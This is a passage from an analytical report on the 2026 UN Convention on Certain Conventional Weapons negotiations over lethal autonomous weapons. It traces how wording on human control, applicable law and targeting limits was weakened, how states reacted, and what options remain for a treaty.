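| Changes to the mission by the weapon | Not "without human intervention" | No such limit |
| Permitted targets | "military objects" | No such limit (gone by July) |
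| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | No such clause |
| Modified weapons | New review for compliance with IHL | No such measure |
| Responsibility | "cannot be transferred to machines" | Kept |

The chair proposed the reversed phrase to try to satisfy states that read "human judgement and control" as a demand for constant supervision. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel, the United Kingdom and Japan supported the change. Canada and Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Norway was "very skeptical" of the reversal but willing to consider it if the rest of the text made clear what human control meant.

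Pakistan's delegate pointed out that "human" modifies only "judgement" in the new phrase, so a reader might conclude that a machine could exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns for this reason. The chair's next sentence largely resolved this by having human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Italy's delegate later confirmed that the report kept this idea. The reversal therefore changed little about who must be in control. It mainly helps governments that want to deny, in later talks, that they ever accepted "human control" as a standard.

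**The law** that users must comply with became narrower. Israel wanted the text to mention only IHL, while Panama, Bangladesh and Pakistan wanted to keep the wider reference to international law. The United States proposed intermediate wording, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which Canada supported and the United Kingdom could accept. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that he had aligned the clause on lawful use with the preamble of the CCW, which every party had already accepted, and had adjusted the clause on control to match.

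Accounts of the final wording differ. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text had narrowed the scope "to only international humanitarian law". But according to the United Nations transcript, the chair described a requirement to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference. Brazil used the same words, and Ireland used nearly the same ones. This phrase is almost certainly the agreed wording, and Human Rights Watch was probably interpreting it.

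Its interpretation is reasonable, since many lawyers treat the phrase as another name for IHL. Norway's delegate read the phrase more broadly, as covering human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Both readings leave out the law on policing, which contains the strictest existing rule on personal control over force. The CCW is a treaty about armed conflict, so its parties were never likely to regulate policing through it. But the guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019 referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", so on this point states agreed to less in 2026 than in 2019.

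Israel openly opposed the reference to ethics. On 1 September its delegate said the clause confusingly mixed legal and ethical considerations with the chain of command, and proposed keeping only the first sentence. Two days later the chair announced that he had split one of the measures, probably this one, into two items, with the opening in one and the rest in the other. The reference to ethics had been removed by the time the group adopted the report.

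Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but does not say which state asked for which cut. The American delegate had said on 3 September that the report must state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one. A state could object to the ethical reference for that reason without being hostile to ethics.

**Predictability and reliability** drew a similar objection. The chair explained that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of IHL and did not share an interpretation of them. He added definitions, but the terms were still removed. Brazil's delegate complained afterwards that all the previous versions of the rolling text had referred to predictability, reliability and traceability. The December version did not, though it did require that users be able to anticipate a weapon's effects.

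It is harder to explain why states dropped the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, since the prohibition added nothing to IHL. Brazil said the group had failed to recognise existing obligations by omitting it. As Panama's delegate pointed out, the omission does not cancel those obligations. But the report contains no sentence that clearly condemns a government's use of an unpredictable weapon.

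The chair had already removed the clause on making and transferring unlawful weapons in his draft of 3 September. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it is the language of treaties, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the removal.

The report lost a requirement for human authorisation in the final hours of negotiation. On 4 September, before the last meeting, Türkiye's delegate still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript. She said it should not prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within limits that a person had authorised. The chair then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates returned at half past seven that evening and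 adopted the report after midnight without the requirement. The following week, Norway and France both listed it among the missing elements. The report now does not clearly address a munition that follows an enemy column out of the area its commander chose.

### How the supporters of human control judged the result

Austria's delegate told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". He complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but he also called the agreement "no minor feat" and a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch described the report as "significantly watered down" but also considered it a solid basis for negotiations. Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of the ethical considerations. Peru was more positive and did not mention them.

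The ICRC told the committee that the report restates general principles but lacks the practical guidance that the weapons' developers and users need. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP article in The Express Tribune, reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling before the text was public.

These governments had little choice but to accept the cuts. On Thursday 3 September, Brazil called any further dilution of the draft "untenable", and Belgium said delegations could not erode it any further. By the end of Friday's session, both had joined a consensus on a text without the requirements on predictability and mission parameters. The group's mandate was about to expire, and without a report they would have gone to the review conference in November with nothing to build on. Governments content with existing law had less to lose from failure,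 so their threats to withhold consent were more credible.

Russia, India and Israel also had a reason to accept some language on human control. They want the subject to stay in the CCW, where they can block what they dislike, and if the GGE had failed after three years, the case for taking it elsewhere would have been stronger. The United States, which had resisted the term "human control" in March, praised the report in September for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding IHL.

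### What the life-and-death principle gained and lost

The agreement strengthened the legal case for human control more than the principle that people are owed a human decision. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to the text, although under consensus this means only that none of them objected. They include Russia, China, Israel and the United States, so no major military power can now easily argue that people may leave compliance with international humanitarian law entirely to a machine. But the report presents control and human judgement as necessary for obeying the law, and a government could accept that while rejecting the principle.

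The statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines is closer to what Costa Rica and the other signatories of the joint replies wanted. But it concerns who is responsible for a death, not who decides on it, and the 2019 guiding principles already contained a similar statement.

The cuts look large compared with the December text, but they did not remove a rule that a person must approve each killing, because no draft had included one. The deleted phrase "due regard for ethical considerations" acknowledged that ethics matters but imposed no duty to act on it. The Martens Clause also remains in the CCW's own preamble, which the report cannot change.

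The more serious loss was the limit on targets to military objects. If the commander in the desert had followed the December measures, she could not have used her munition against soldiers. Under the September report she probably can, if she judges the likely effects and keeps enough control to comply with IHL.

### Growing support for negotiations

While the text became weaker, more states came to support a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said they were willing to start negotiating in the CCW from the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the convention and three observers. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Peru joined the statement, as did France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan.

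By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention. A month later the figure was 76, including 70 parties. Those parties made up about 55 per cent of the convention's membership, up from 30 per cent a year before. During the review conference in November, more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty, according to the coalition's count in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

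Vote totals in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee are larger because all 193 UN members can take part. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution that asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a firmer text, which the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

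These figures measure support for negotiating, not support for the life-and-death principle. France and Germany signed the 2025 statement, yet they derive human control from IHL. A government might also want a treaty because it expects to keep the text mild. Voting for negotiations in New York commits a state to little, since it can still reject particular clauses in Geneva.

### The review conference of November 2026

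The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal did not achieve consensus. *Liên hợp quốc chưa đạt thỏa thuận kiểm soát “robot sát thủ”*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, describes their aim as rules to prevent or limit machines deciding to take human lives without human control or accountability. This wording is close to the principle's, but "without human control" is also consistent with the derived version.

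Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The GGE will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form at the end of that period.

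A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the result should be a treaty. Under the new mandate, the group can spend two years on a text and then recommend guidelines, and any party that prefers guidelines can refuse to agree to anything stronger. The verb may make little difference to the daily work, since delegates bargained over every clause in September although their mandate at the time did not mention negotiation.

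The mandate still goes further than the old one, which covered only "elements of an instrument". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". It missed Guterres's goal of a treaty by the end of 2026, however, and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". In September, Austria and Ireland had said that more discussion without negotiation would not be enough, and Panama had proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days if the parties merely repeated the old mandate. The American delegation had instead asked for several years with more sessions and separate subgroups for legal and technical questions.

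The subject of the new talks matters more for the principle than their length. A News reports that the instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it, "alongside other possible measures". The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which states can only regulate. A requirement for human control derived from IHL fits this task well. Supporters of a requirement independent of IHL would have to introduce it under the "other possible measures". The ICRC's ban on anti-personnel weapons would probably have to come in the same way, because the ICRC describes it as additional to IHL.

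Even if states agreed on a protocol, it would bind only those that accepted it, and under the CCW it would not enter into force until six months after 20 states had accepted it.

### Other ways to a treaty

The parties could use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority obtain a negotiating conference. Panama's delegate raised this option in September, referring to a paper on options by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough, if all of them were willing to start without Russia and the United States. That is doubtful, since France, for one, said it would work towards a mandate that could achieve consensus.

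Under Article 8, states must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A state that failed to stop negotiations from starting could therefore still try to block the resulting protocol, unless the conference agreed on different rules.

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could stop a treaty there. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty at a UN conference, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. But the most important states can ignore a treaty adopted by vote. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a ban on nuclear weapons at a conference the Assembly had convened, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban.

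Willing governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines. After the CCW's parties agreed only to limited restrictions in 1996, Canada invited other states to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, though the United States, Russia, China and India did not. A similar group could adopt the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, or even a rule that a person must approve each attack expected to kill someone, without needing the agreement of states that oppose it.

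Singapore's delegate told the preparatory committee that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating the weapons stayed out. The mine treaty is partly a counterexample, since legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended even though large producers never joined. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

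But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the mine treaty, citing the danger from neighbouring Russia, which is not a member. Finland did so in July, two months before it joined the 42-state call for negotiations on autonomous weapons.
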